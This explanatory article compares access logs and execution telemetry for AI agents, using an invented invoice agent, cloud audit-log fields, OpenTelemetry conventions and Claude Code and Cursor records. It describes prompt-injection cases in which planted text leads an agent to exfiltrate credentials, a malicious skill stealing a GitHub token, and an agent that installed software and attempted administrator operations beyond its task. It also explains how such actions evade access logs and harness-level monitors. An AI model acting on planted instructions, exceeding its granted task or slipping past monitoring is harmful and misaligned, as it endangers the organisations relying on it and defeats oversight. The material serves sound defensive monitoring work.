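# Execution telemetry and access logs for AI agents: what each records and what each can reveal

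## What do an access log and execution telemetry each record?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model specifies, such as querying a database, running a command or sending a message. Two kinds of record can show what an agent did. An access log records, for each request to a resource, which identity made it, what operation it was for, when it was made, and whether the rules allowed it. Execution telemetry records the tools the agent called, the programs it started, the files it opened and the network addresses it contacted during a run.

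The service that holds the data writes the access log as requests arrive. Execution telemetry comes from the software that runs the agent's model and from the operating system underneath it. An organisation that uses a cloud provider will usually have some access logs already, because providers write some automatically. Execution telemetry usually exists only where someone has arranged to collect it.

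### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and returns the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word for the program that supplies the loop and execution logic of the company's Codex coding agents.

A run begins when the harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request to take an action such as running a command or querying a database. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which replies again. *Agent loop*, part of Anthropic's documentation for building agents on its Claude models, explains that this cycle repeats until the model produces a response with no tool calls. A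 question about which files are in a folder might take two or three passes, while reworking a module of code can take dozens of tool calls. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent works in much the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that each pass is exactly one call to the model, which receives the full conversation history every time.

The model therefore reaches databases, disks and everything else only through the harness or a program that the harness started. Such a program can start other programs, open files and contact servers without another tool call, so a record kept by the harness alone can be incomplete.

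A database receives a request with credentials attached and checks what the owner of those credentials may do. It has no direct information about the model. Some agents use the credentials of the person they work for. Others use a service account, which is a non-human identity for programs, and several agents may share one. On Google Cloud, an operator can attach a service account to a virtual machine. Applications on the machine that use Google's client libraries then take on that identity automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*.

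### An invoice agent

Consider an invented company, Example Co, whose finance team uses an agent to prepare a daily invoice. The agent runs on a Linux virtual machine in Google Cloud, and its harness offers the model three tools: `read_table`, `write_pdf` and `send_email`. It works under a service account called `billing-jobs`, which two other programs in the finance team also use. The agent has permission to:

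- read every row of the table `charges` in BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse;
- start a converter program called `make-pdf` and create files in the folder `/srv/invoices`;
- send mail through the company's mail server to any address inside the company.

A usual run starts at six in the morning and goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions and the date.
2. The model calls `read_table`, and the harness fetches the previous day's charges, about 40 rows.
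3. The model drafts the invoice and calls `write_pdf`. The harness starts `make-pdf`, which writes one file.
4. The model calls `send_email` with that file and the address `accounts@example.com`.
5. The model replies with a short confirmation and no tool call, and the run ends.

That makes three tool calls and four model calls, with one model call per pass. The agent's permissions allow much more than it usually does. It could write to any colleague at any hour, and nothing limits how often it reads the table or how many rows it takes.

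### An access-log record, field by field

Google Cloud calls its access logs audit logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says they help a customer establish "who did what, where, and when?" Each entry has a timestamp, the resource it applies to, the name of the service and a payload with the details, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs*. Its *AuditLog* reference defines the payload's fields, and its *BigQuery audit logs overview* lists the operations and permissions that apply to BigQuery.

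When the invoice agent reads its table, the main fields of the entry would look roughly like this. The field names are Google's, and the company's details are invented.

| What it records | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `principalEmail` | `billing-jobs@example-co.iam.gserviceaccount.com` |
| Origin | `callerIp` | `10.0.0.12` |
| Service | `serviceName` | `bigquery.googleapis.com` |
| Operation | `methodName` | `google.cloud.bigquery.v2.TableDataService.List` |
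| Resource | `resourceName` | `projects/example-co/datasets/billing/tables/charges` |
| Permission required | `permission` | `bigquery.tables.getData` |
| Decision | `granted` | `true` |
| Outcome | `status` | empty (no error) |
| Time | `timestamp` | `2026-10-05T06:00:09Z` |

The account `billing-jobs`, on a machine with the internal address 10.0.0.12, requested rows of the `charges` table from BigQuery at 6:00:09, and BigQuery allowed the request.

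The decision and the outcome are separate fields because a request can have permission and still fail. A sample entry in Google Cloud's *Introduction to audit logs in BigQuery* shows an operation that failed because the dataset did not exist. A reviewer who looks only for refusals would miss this error. If a request needs several permissions or touches several resources, the entry has a separate decision for each pair of resource and permission.

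The identity field alone may not show which program made a call. `billing-jobs` could be the invoice agent or either of the two programs that share the account. If a program authenticated with a service account key, Google Cloud includes the name of that key in the entry, so the programs can be distinguished if they use separate keys. If a person acted as the service account using short-lived credentials, the entry generally includes both the account and the person. When an agent works under a user's own identity, the user's address appears as the caller, and an application identifier may be the only sign that software was acting for them. The entry can also include the name of the client software, but the caller supplies that name and Google Cloud does not authenticate it. Google Cloud also defines a field for callers that are agents, `callerAgent`, but its documented type has no fields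 inside it.

An entry can also contain part of the request. In Google Cloud's *Audit log example*, which records a write to the Bigtable database, the request section identifies the table, the row and the group of columns, but not the value written. Google Cloud states that requests and responses in the log should never include user-generated data such as file contents. Where applicable, the entry can give the number of items that a listing or query returned, so a reviewer could tell 40 rows from 40,000. BigQuery entries may also include the text of a database query, which can reveal a lot about what the caller was looking for. The entries record calls but, according to Google Cloud, "don't describe the impact of the API calls". They also do not record what the caller did with the rows afterwards.

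Some requests leave no entry in an access log. Google Cloud always logs changes to the configuration of resources, but logs of access to data are off by default for every service except BigQuery. Google Cloud says this is because they can be quite large. If Example Co kept its PDFs in Google's file storage, the default settings would leave no entry when the agent saved one. Even in BigQuery, listing the tables in a dataset or fetching a table's description produces no audit entry. Google Cloud says it may omit such operations because they are high-volume, have little auditing value, or are covered by another log. If an agent listed a company's tables and then read one, only the read would appear in the log.

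Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, similarly records who made a request, which service it was sent to, the action and its parameters, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. By default, it too logs management events but not data events. Its log files do not keep events in any specific order, so anyone reconstructing a sequence of steps has to sort the entries first.

### The four kinds of execution record

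Three terms from operating systems are necessary here.

A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number. When one process starts another, they are called parent and child. On the invoice agent's machine, the harness is the parent process and `make-pdf` is its child.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the disk, the memory and the network card, and an ordinary program can reach them only through the kernel.

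A system call is a program's request to the kernel. On Linux, a program uses `execve` to start a program, `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach a network address. The kernel checks whether the process is allowed to make the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns a result.

Execution telemetry comes from both the harness and the kernel. The harness can record tool calls, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for formatting and transporting such records, provides a common layout for them. The other three kinds of record come from system calls, which a collector on Linux can capture with eBPF, a facility that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Products differ in the exact names and number of fields, but the main ones are listed below.

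| Record | Main fields | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Session, tool name, arguments, start and end time, result or error | `write_pdf`, with the invoice text and a file name; success after two seconds |
| Process start | Process number, parent's number, program path, arguments, user account, time | Process 412 (the harness) starts `make-pdf` as process 418 |
| File open | Process number, file path, reading or writing, success or error, time | Process 418 opens `/srv/invoices/2026-10-05.pdf` for writing |
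| Network connection | Process number, destination address and port, success or error, time | Process 412 connects to the mail server |

The tool-call record is the closest to the task. It contains the tool's name and the arguments the model chose, so a reviewer can see that the agent meant to write an invoice. But it covers only what passed through the harness. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight*, which describes a monitoring system for agents, that application-level monitoring is easy to bypass because a single shell command can escape it. If `make-pdf` opened a second file or contacted a server on the internet, the tool-call record would still show one successful call to `write_pdf`.

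Kernel records would show the second file and the server, whichever program was responsible. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues monitor process, file and network events together. In their example, an agent told to find and fix a bug may read source files, start a compiler and run tests, and each step appears as system calls. These events don't record purpose, so a process that writes a data analysis script can produce the same sequence of events as one that writes a malicious script.

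The kernel's records also contain limited detail. A file-open record contains the path and whether the process requested read or write access, but not the file's contents. A connection record contains a numerical address and a port, but not the data sent or, in most cases, the name of the website. A collector can gather more, but doing so takes more storage and reduces privacy.

On an ordinary morning, the invoice agent leaves one entry in BigQuery's access log and probably another in the mail server's log. Its execution telemetry contains three tool calls, the start of `make-pdf`, the creation of the PDF, and connections to the model provider, BigQuery and the mail server. It also contains many events of no interest, because even a simple program opens dozens of system files when it starts.

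### Allowed, done and usual

Someone reviewing an agent's run has to answer three separate questions: whether the rules allowed each action, what happened, and whether that was usual for the agent.

The access log records whether each request it covers was allowed. The operating system makes similar decisions about access to local files and programs, and when it refuses, the only trace may be a file-open record containing an error. The access log also records the events that the service could observe, and execution telemetry records most of the rest.

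Neither record has a field for whether an action was usual. To judge that, a reviewer has to compare the run with a baseline, which is a description of the agent's usual behaviour. This is harder for agents than for ordinary software. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps. No programmer has fixed the order of those steps, so two harmless runs of the same task can differ. A baseline for the invoice agent has to come from its past runs or from a person who knows the job and writes down what to expect.

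Whether an action is permitted doesn't determine whether it is normal for the agent. Suppose the invoice agent reads the `charges` table twice one morning. Both access log entries show `granted: true`, and the tool-call records show that the first read timed out and the model tried again. Whether this is unusual depends on how often reads have timed out before. If `make-pdf` looks for a font every morning in a folder it has no permission to open, receives an error and uses another font, that behavior is normal for this agent even though the rules forbid it.

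## Why can a record of permitted actions miss abnormal behaviour?

A permission check depends on the identity making the request, the operation and the resource. Some systems also let an administrator add conditions, such as the time of day, but each check still concerns only one request.

Whether a request is abnormal also depends on the agent's history, its present task and the order of its steps. Reading Example Co's `charges` table at midnight would be unusual for an agent that has only ever run at six in the morning. Reading last year's charges would be odd for an agent preparing yesterday's invoice, although an agent preparing an annual report would need them. Reading the table and sending the email are both part of the invoice agent's usual work, but if it sent the email first, the invoice could not contain the right charges.

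The same operation can be routine for one agent and strange for another. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company recorded the actions of coding agents on more than 1,100 machines. Those agents read `.env` files constantly, because programmers keep connection settings there, often including passwords. The invoice agent has never needed such a file, so it would be strange for it to read one.

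An access log contains the facts that the permission check used. By reading many entries together, a reviewer can infer some of the missing context, such as the agent's earlier requests and their order. But the log usually omits the agent's task and any step that didn't involve a request to the logged resource.

### Two runs with the same access log

The invoice agent at Example Co. has two possible runs on the same morning. In run A, it reads 40 rows, writes the PDF and emails it to the accounts team.

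In run B, one of the 40 rows contains a customer note with an instruction to add a certain line to the invoice. The model adds the line. The converter `make-pdf` treats it as a command, as some document converters do, and starts an archive program. The archive program opens a credential file that another finance program keeps on the same machine and adds it to an archive. `make-pdf` sends the archive to 203.0.113.50, an address that the agent has never contacted. It then writes the PDF, and the agent emails it as usual.

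| Record | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| BigQuery's access log | `billing-jobs` reads `charges`; allowed; 40 rows | The same |
| Mail server's log | One message to `accounts@example.com` | The same |
| Programs started | `make-pdf` | `make-pdf` and the archive program |
| Files opened, apart from system files | The PDF | The PDF, the credential file and the archive |
| Addresses contacted | Model provider, BigQuery, mail server | The same three and 203.0.113.50 |

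The rules allow every action in run B. Example Co meant to grant only the permissions the job requires, but the harness's Linux account can start any ordinary program and read the other program's credential file. No network rule blocks the outgoing connection.

BigQuery received the same single request in each run, so its log can record only that request. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that signs an agent's requests to services, and what this component can observe is limited in the same way. It can record every request that needs a credential, including those it refuses. Editing a local file needs no credential, so any record of an edit has to come from the agent's own runtime, and the design labels it as coming from there.

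*What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a real attack with a similar effect. Researchers at their company, Datadog, found a malicious skill (a package of instructions for a coding agent) and reproduced its behaviour in a controlled test. While the harness was preparing the skill's text, a command inside it fetched the user's GitHub credential and sent it to the attacker. The model later refused to run the skill, but the credential had already been sent. A command that prints a credential already stored on the machine need not contact GitHub, so GitHub's access log could have no entry for the theft.

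### Why a better detector does not help

Suppose Example Co buys a detector, a program that reads the access log and flags suspicious runs. Runs A and B have identical logs, so the detector gives the same answer for both. It either flags both, which is a false alarm for run A, or flags neither and misses run B. A larger model or more training data makes no difference, because the input is the same. Adding all the earlier log entries doesn't help either if both runs follow the same history.

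Flagging mornings at random wouldn't make the detector useful. Suppose one in a thousand mornings with this log is a run B, and the detector flags a tenth of these mornings at random. It would catch a tenth of the thefts and raise about 999 false alarms for each theft it caught.

Fault-diagnosis engineers have a general version of this argument. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) describes a system as a set of states connected by steps, only some of which an observer can see. A fault is one of the hidden steps. A "diagnoser" must stay silent on every fault-free run and raise an alarm once at least Δ steps have passed since a fault. Let F be the set of observation sequences that runs with a fault at least Δ steps old can produce, and N the set that fault-free runs can produce. A diagnoser with delay Δ exists exactly when F and N have no sequence in common (F ∩ N = ∅).

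The delay matters because a fault may become visible later. Cassez gives an example in which a faulty run and a fault-free run produce the same observations however long the observer waits, so no diagnoser can exist. In run B, waiting might help, because if the thief later used the stolen credential, the service that accepts it might log a request from an unfamiliar address. But that entry would be in another service's log and would appear only after the theft.

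The other remedy is to make more steps observable. If Example Co recorded which programs started, the records of the two runs would differ as soon as `make-pdf` started the archive program.

### What widens the gap for agents

Any program can produce the same access log in two different runs. Several aspects of how organisations deploy agents make this more likely or make the log harder to interpret.

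The simplest reason is that an organisation often gives an agent standing access to everything its tasks might require, while any one task uses only a small part of it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach a payments service. The rule doesn't restrict which payments the agent may make, and a log that records only the connection doesn't show which ones it made.

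A shared service account's history mixes the activity of every program that uses it. If another program that uses `billing-jobs` copies the whole `charges` table every night, a read of 40,000 rows is normal for the account. The same read by the invoice agent may then go unnoticed unless the programs use separate keys.

Agents that work under a person's own account cause a similar problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that services often log the agent's actions and the person's indistinguishably. *Five Primitives* claims that this happens in every downstream log, which is a little too strong, because Google Cloud can record an application identifier alongside the user's address. Elastic points out that security software on a developer's own machine can't tell a coding agent from the developer either, because the agent runs under the developer's account in processes that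 the developer launched.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes credentials that carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that a service can log both. Such logs would help Example Co identify which program read the table, but they would not distinguish run A from run B, because the same agent made the same request in both.

### Confused deputies and hidden instructions

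In run B, the customer who wrote the note had no permission to open the credential file, but the agent's account did, and the customer's text was enough to get the agent to open it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in the directory where the compiler was kept, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

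Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were its own permission to write in SYSX and the permissions of whoever ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A file access log at Tymshare would have shown the compiler writing to a directory it was allowed to write to.

An agent has the same difficulty more broadly, since text can redirect its whole course of action, not only the name of one file. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems and states that user requests, files and tool results all lead to actions with the user's full authority. An attacker can therefore try to direct an agent by writing something it will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues used this technique in a test to turn a software-building task into the theft of a system file.

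Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, examines the "hijacked authorized agent" on shared scientific supercomputers. Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's output, where an attacker has planted instructions. If the agent then reads files from project B, it has gone beyond its task but stayed within the account's permissions, so the system records a legitimate member of project B reading that project's files.

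Li also describes how an attacker could spread a leak over several agents. One agent writes a file containing instructions, a second reads protected data, and a third includes that data in a request to an approved model provider. Each step is ordinary for the agent that takes it, so a reviewer who checks each agent's log separately may find nothing wrong. Li's position paper does not report how often such attacks succeed.

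An agent can stray from its task without an attacker's involvement. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It made changes within one project, then across the whole system, and then attempted operations reserved for administrators. The lead researcher noticed after about 12 minutes and stopped it. A later forensic review found 107 unauthorised skill directories on the disk.

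*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing an agent that controls tools, argues that investigators will struggle to tell prompt injection from a harmful mistake unless they have a record of how the agent reached its decision. An access log can show which request arrived, but the text that prompted the request is normally in the harness's records, if it was kept.

### What access logs do expose

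None of this makes access logs useless for finding abnormal behaviour. Security teams have compared them with baselines for decades.

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed that operators of mainframe computers use audit records to establish normal ranges for each user, then look for unusual times, frequency or volume of use, or unusual patterns of reference to programs and data. Jackson, Stallings and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory designed NADIR, a system that summarised each user's network activity in weekly profiles and compared them with rules written by experts.

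Cloud providers now sell detection of abnormal behaviour as a standard service. AWS (2022) announced that its monitoring product GuardDuty would model requests to read, write and delete stored data, and raise an alert for unusual locations or volumes. For requests to AWS services more generally, *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists the identity, location and specific operation among the factors the model tracks. Microsoft's detections for agents flag an agent that tries to reach resources it doesn't usually access, signs in more often than usual, or fails to reach something it has no permission for. Microsoft runs all of these detections offline, so they can reveal a problem but can't block the request.

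These methods would catch many failures of the invoice agent. A read of 40,000 rows at three in the morning would stand out in BigQuery's log, unless other users of `billing-jobs` do the same. If the agent tried to read a table of salaries, the log would show a refusal, and even one could be enough for someone to ask why.

A company can also move an action to where an access log will cover it. If Example Co kept its credentials in a secrets service instead of a local file, the agent would have to request them, and the service could log the request. On Google Cloud, the company would first have to turn that log on. AWS says GuardDuty can flag unusual requests for stored passwords and keys, whether single or in a series.

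The method has limits even where the log is complete. James P. Anderson Co. distinguished an intruder using someone else's identity, who adds activity to the account, from a legitimate user misusing their own access, who may add none. It judged that no satisfactory statistical method would detect a user who takes two extra records they have permission to read. The invoice agent reads about 40 rows a day and the number varies, so a reviewer could not tell from a count of 42 that anything was wrong.

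It also described a "clandestine" user, who had to seize control of the machine before working below the level at which the system collects audit data. The invoice agent can work outside BigQuery's log with ordinary permissions, because that log doesn't cover the local disk.

### What the argument proves

If an abnormal run and a normal run leave the same entries in a given set of logs, no detector that reads only those logs can separate them. This limit depends on which logs are kept. A firewall log of outgoing connections would separate run A from run B, so a company that already keeps one has less to gain from other telemetry.

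The argument doesn't prove that such pairs are common or that abnormal runs are harmful. Finding out how common the pairs are would require measuring real deployments. After monitoring Datadog's own agents, Levine and colleagues concluded that a departure from the baseline is a reason to investigate but is not by itself evidence of malicious activity.

Execution telemetry can miss abnormal behaviour too. Suppose the customer's note had caused the model to print a different bank account number on the invoice. The programs, files and addresses would be the same as in run A, so kernel records alone could not reveal the change. The tool-call record would contain the altered number, because the model passed it to `write_pdf`, but a reviewer would need to know the right number to notice the error. Li notes that a log of an agent's actions shows what the agent chose to do, but not whether the choice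 came from its task or from text that an attacker planted.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with a learned baseline, including the sequence of its tool calls, their arguments and the resources it reaches. An access log may cover the resources well, but it usually covers the tool calls and their arguments only where a call becomes a request to the logged service.

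### Would narrower permissions remove the problem?

One could reply that run B is a failure of permissions, which Example Co should fix before it records anything else. The converter didn't need to start other programs, and the invoice job doesn't require another program's credentials.

Hardy drew this conclusion from the compiler incident and proposed capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for its statistics file, and the user would have passed it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file could not have passed a capability for it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that capabilities are the answer to the same problem in agents.

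For the invoice agent, this reply is largely right. Example Co could run `make-pdf` under an account that can't start other programs and can open only the files it needs, and it could limit outgoing connections to the three usual destinations. Run B would then fail when `make-pdf` tried to start the archive program. The company should add these restrictions whatever it decides about telemetry. But BigQuery's log would still be the same for both runs, so the company would need a record from the machine to learn of the attempt.

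These restrictions would not stop the agent from sending the altered bank account number, because sending it takes only the agent's three ordinary steps. To stop it, someone would have to write a narrower rule that checks the content of the invoice.

Agents with less predictable work are harder to restrict. A coding agent, for example, may need to start programs that nobody listed in advance. Li recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task, but leaves open how a user should define the task when the work is exploratory and which part of the system should enforce the limit. Even much simpler software was hard to restrict at Tymshare, where Hardy recalls that the rule for whether a program could open a file grew to fourteen logical operators and that each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

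An agent needs some authority to do its job, and it can misuse whatever authority it has. Lunt (1988) argued in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* that no combination of technologies can stop legitimate human users from abusing their authority. James P. Anderson Co. had expected better access controls to increase the need for audit records, since those would be almost the only way to find actions that were "authorized but excessive". Narrower permissions make such actions easier to find, because an agent that can start only one program and reach only three addresses has a short baseline of normal behaviour.

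## What do an agent's own tool-call records contain?

The harness handles every tool call the model makes, so it can record the call, its arguments and its result together. Some harnesses also record the user's request and who approved each call, information that access logs rarely contain.

### Three places to record a tool call

The most direct place to record an agent's tool calls is inside the harness. Some harnesses have a built-in export that sends records to a server the customer chooses, often in OpenTelemetry's format. Some offer hooks, which are points in the agent loop where the harness runs a program the customer supplies and passes it a description of the current step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both. Anthropic says that its Agent SDK, a library for building other agents, runs Claude Code as a child process and uses Claude Code's telemetry. An agent built with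 this library can therefore export the same records as Claude Code.

A gateway, a program that passes calls from agents to their tools, can also record them. This is easiest when the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data, because every call then has the same form. In an example from an MCP proposal, the message contains the method `tools/call`, the tool name `get_weather`, the location "New York" and an identifier for tracing the request. A gateway can copy these details and can also block the call. Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference* has a field for that decision, so a customer can search for every blocked call.

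One gateway can record calls from several harnesses, but only the calls that go through it. Claude Code runs shell commands and edits files with built-in tools that don't use MCP, so an MCP gateway would record neither.

The third place to record a tool call is the tool itself. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, says a company can usually see which tools the model picked, but not what happened inside the MCP server, the program that offers tools through MCP. The server's developer can record the tool call, but according to Elastic this takes extra code, because automatic instrumentation captures only standard operations such as web requests and database queries. If another company runs the server, the agent's owner may never receive those records.

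The tracing identifier can link records from all three places if each place keeps it. Claude Code can send a tracing identifier to MCP servers it reaches over HTTP, but only if someone has turned on its tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

In OpenTelemetry, a "span" is a record of one operation with a start and an end, and a "trace" is a group of spans that share an identifier. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for operations and fields, meant to let one company's software read another's records.

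OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the operations `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for calling a model, and `execute_tool` for calling a tool. A typical run of Example Co's invoice agent could appear as one `invoke_agent` span containing four `chat` spans and three `execute_tool` spans.

An `invoke_agent` span must record the operation name and the model provider. It should also include the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when available. The agent's name would help Example Co distinguish the invoice agent from the two other programs that use `billing-jobs`. A library should leave out the messages sent to the model unless the user opts in.

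These conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry labels almost all of them "Development", except a few general fields such as the type of error. Datadog says the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains them in the old one. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry.

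The field names have also changed between versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the name of each `execute_tool` span. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry says that libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones. Two agents at the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

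### Claude Code's events

Claude Code sends its records through OpenTelemetry but mostly uses its own field names. Anthropic's monitoring documentation lists more than 25 kinds of event, five of which cover the main steps of a run.

| Event | When Claude Code logs it | Main fields | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | A user submits a prompt, or Claude Code starts a turn on its own | Length of the prompt | The text |
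| `api_request` | It sends a request to the model | Model, token counts, estimated cost, duration | The messages |
| `tool_decision` | A person or a setting accepts or rejects a tool call | Tool name, decision, source of the decision | The command or other arguments |
| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | Tool name, success or failure, duration, size of input and result | The arguments, error message and output |
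| `api_error` | A request to the model fails | Error message, status code, number of attempts | The messages |

Several identifiers link the events. `session.id` groups the events of a session, and `prompt.id` groups those that followed one prompt. `tool_use_id` links the decision about a call to its result. Since version 2.1.310, `request_id` has also linked a tool call to the model response that contained it. A reviewer who finds a suspicious command can therefore trace it back to that response, and then to the prompt that started the work.

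The events identify the user less reliably. If a developer signs in with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. If Claude Code uses an API key or reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the events usually identify only the installation and the session. They also don't include the machine's name, so a company that wants to compare them with kernel records has to add it.

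The `tool_decision` event shows how a call got permission. Its `source` field separates a person's answer from an automatic decision. The value `user_temporary` means someone approved the call when asked, while `config` usually means a rule, a setting or an automatic classifier decided without asking. The field doesn't identify which rule applied. If a user at the command line chooses never to be asked about a command again, later calls that match that choice also appear as `config`, so an automatic approval may rest on a decision a person made weeks earlier.

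A rejected call has a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`. Claude Code also denies a call when the classifier runs but gives no usable verdict, and Anthropic warns against reading this as a finding that the call was unsafe. A detector that only counted rejections would mix these classifier failures with calls blocked as unsafe.

### What Claude Code redacts

Claude Code exports nothing to a company's server until someone turns on the export, and even then it leaves out most content. Suppose Example Co had built the invoice agent with Anthropic's library and supplied its three tools through its own MCP server. By default, the records of a usual run would show three successful calls to `mcp_tool`, because Claude Code replaces the names of tools on such servers with that label. A reviewer would have the duration and size of each call but could not tell from the name which call sent the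 email.

An administrator can add content with separate settings:

- `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds tool names, shell commands, arguments and error messages.
- `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` adds the user's prompts. It also adds the model's replies, unless the administrator uses another setting to keep them out.
- `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` adds the output of many tools, including the contents of files, but only to traces.
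- `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` adds the full conversation with the model, apart from the model's extended thinking, which Claude Code always removes.

Anthropic warns that the added detail can be as sensitive as the session itself. It can also be incomplete, because Claude Code shortens any argument in the `tool_input` field that is longer than 512 characters and limits the whole field to about 4,000. If the invoice agent passed a long invoice to `write_pdf` as one argument, a wrong bank account number near the end might not appear there. Shell commands have a separate field, which Claude Code doesn't shorten.

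### Cursor's hooks

Elastic used hooks to record the actions of Cursor, another coding agent. When Cursor is about to run a shell command, it starts the customer's program and sends it a description of the command. For some events, Cursor then waits for the program to tell it whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. A hook can therefore control an agent as well as record what it does.

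Elastic used its hooks only to record. Its script approves every action before writing anything to disk, so a logging fault can't hold up the agent. The company judged that developers would uninstall a system that slowed them down.

Elastic's sample record shows an agent running a project's tests with `npm test -- --watch=false`. It includes the time, user, machine, model, session, tool name and full command, as well as the original description from Cursor. Claude Code's default events omit the machine's name and the command, but they have a separate field for the source of each approval, which Elastic's record lacks.

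Claude Code's and Cursor's tool-call records are both incomplete by default, for different reasons. Anthropic decides what Claude Code's export can contain, and the customer chooses how much of it to turn on. With Cursor's hooks, the customer writes a script that selects what to keep from the data Cursor passes to it.

### Elastic's own deployment

Elastic sells software for storing and searching records like these, and its accounts describe its own security team using its products. The accounts are more useful for their practical details than as independent evidence that the approach works.

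Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how a team at Elastic collected events from Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Both programs run on employees' machines and send events to a collector program, which checks a token, labels each event by the program that sent it, and writes it to Elasticsearch, Elastic's database.

Claude Code leaves out prompts and arguments by default, but Niemi states that Cowork includes full details automatically once an administrator has set up the export. A company that checked only Claude Code's settings could collect far more from Cowork than it expected.

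Most of the difficulties Niemi describes concern data format. Elasticsearch at first stored numbers such as cost and duration as text labels, so the team could not sum or average them. Tool arguments arrived as a single string of JSON, a text format for structured data, and the team had to add a step to split it into searchable parts.

Elastic had a similar problem with Cursor. The first version of its script kept the user's identity and Cursor's original description, but the same command could appear in different places depending on the type of event. The team rewrote the script to copy the tool name, command, file path and MCP server into fixed fields. The new version also kept the original description, so it didn't lose new details when Cursor's format changed.

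Two other faults stopped the records without an obvious error. Cursor could not run a script from a folder with a space in its path, and it ignored new hook settings until someone restarted it. Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine while no events arrived. OpenTelemetry (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that a system stopped reporting.

To protect privacy, Elastic's script for Cursor records commands, file paths and tool names but not file contents, prompts or model responses. Only a small team can read the records, and the script deletes local copies after 30 days. Before the rollout, the company published an internal page explaining what data it would collect and who could search that data. Elastic says employees asked about unusual cases but did not object to the idea.

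In the first two months, the script recorded more than 13 million events from nearly 900 users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. It also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86% of which had only one or two users. Until then, the company's list had included only the servers people remembered to report. These figures describe agent use at one company and don't measure how often such records would expose an attack.

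### The lack of a shared format

Harnesses and monitoring tools use different field names even for the tool that an agent called. For example, TruLens' *MCP Instrumentation* documents a third-party project that has its own field names.

| Source of the record | Field containing the tool's name |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Claude Code, built-in tool | `tool_name` |
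| Claude Code, company's own MCP tool | `mcp_tool_name`, inside `tool_parameters`, if details are on |
| Elastic's script for Cursor | `tool_name` |
| TruLens | `ai.observability.mcp.tool_name` |

A company that uses several harnesses therefore has to convert their records to a common format before it can search them together. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* describes Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs that does this. Beacon sets up OpenTelemetry export in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, installs hooks in Cursor, and converts the resulting records into one JSON log. Unlike Claude Code, it records full telemetry by default, with options to leave out prompts, command output and code changes. It doesn't monitor processes or the kernel.

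Justin D'Souza, chief executive of Asymptote Labs, told Help Net Security that nobody has settled on a standard for rules that detect suspicious agent activity, and he blames the lack of a common schema. He has a product to sell, but the table above supports him. A rule written for one harness's fields won't work on another's without translation.

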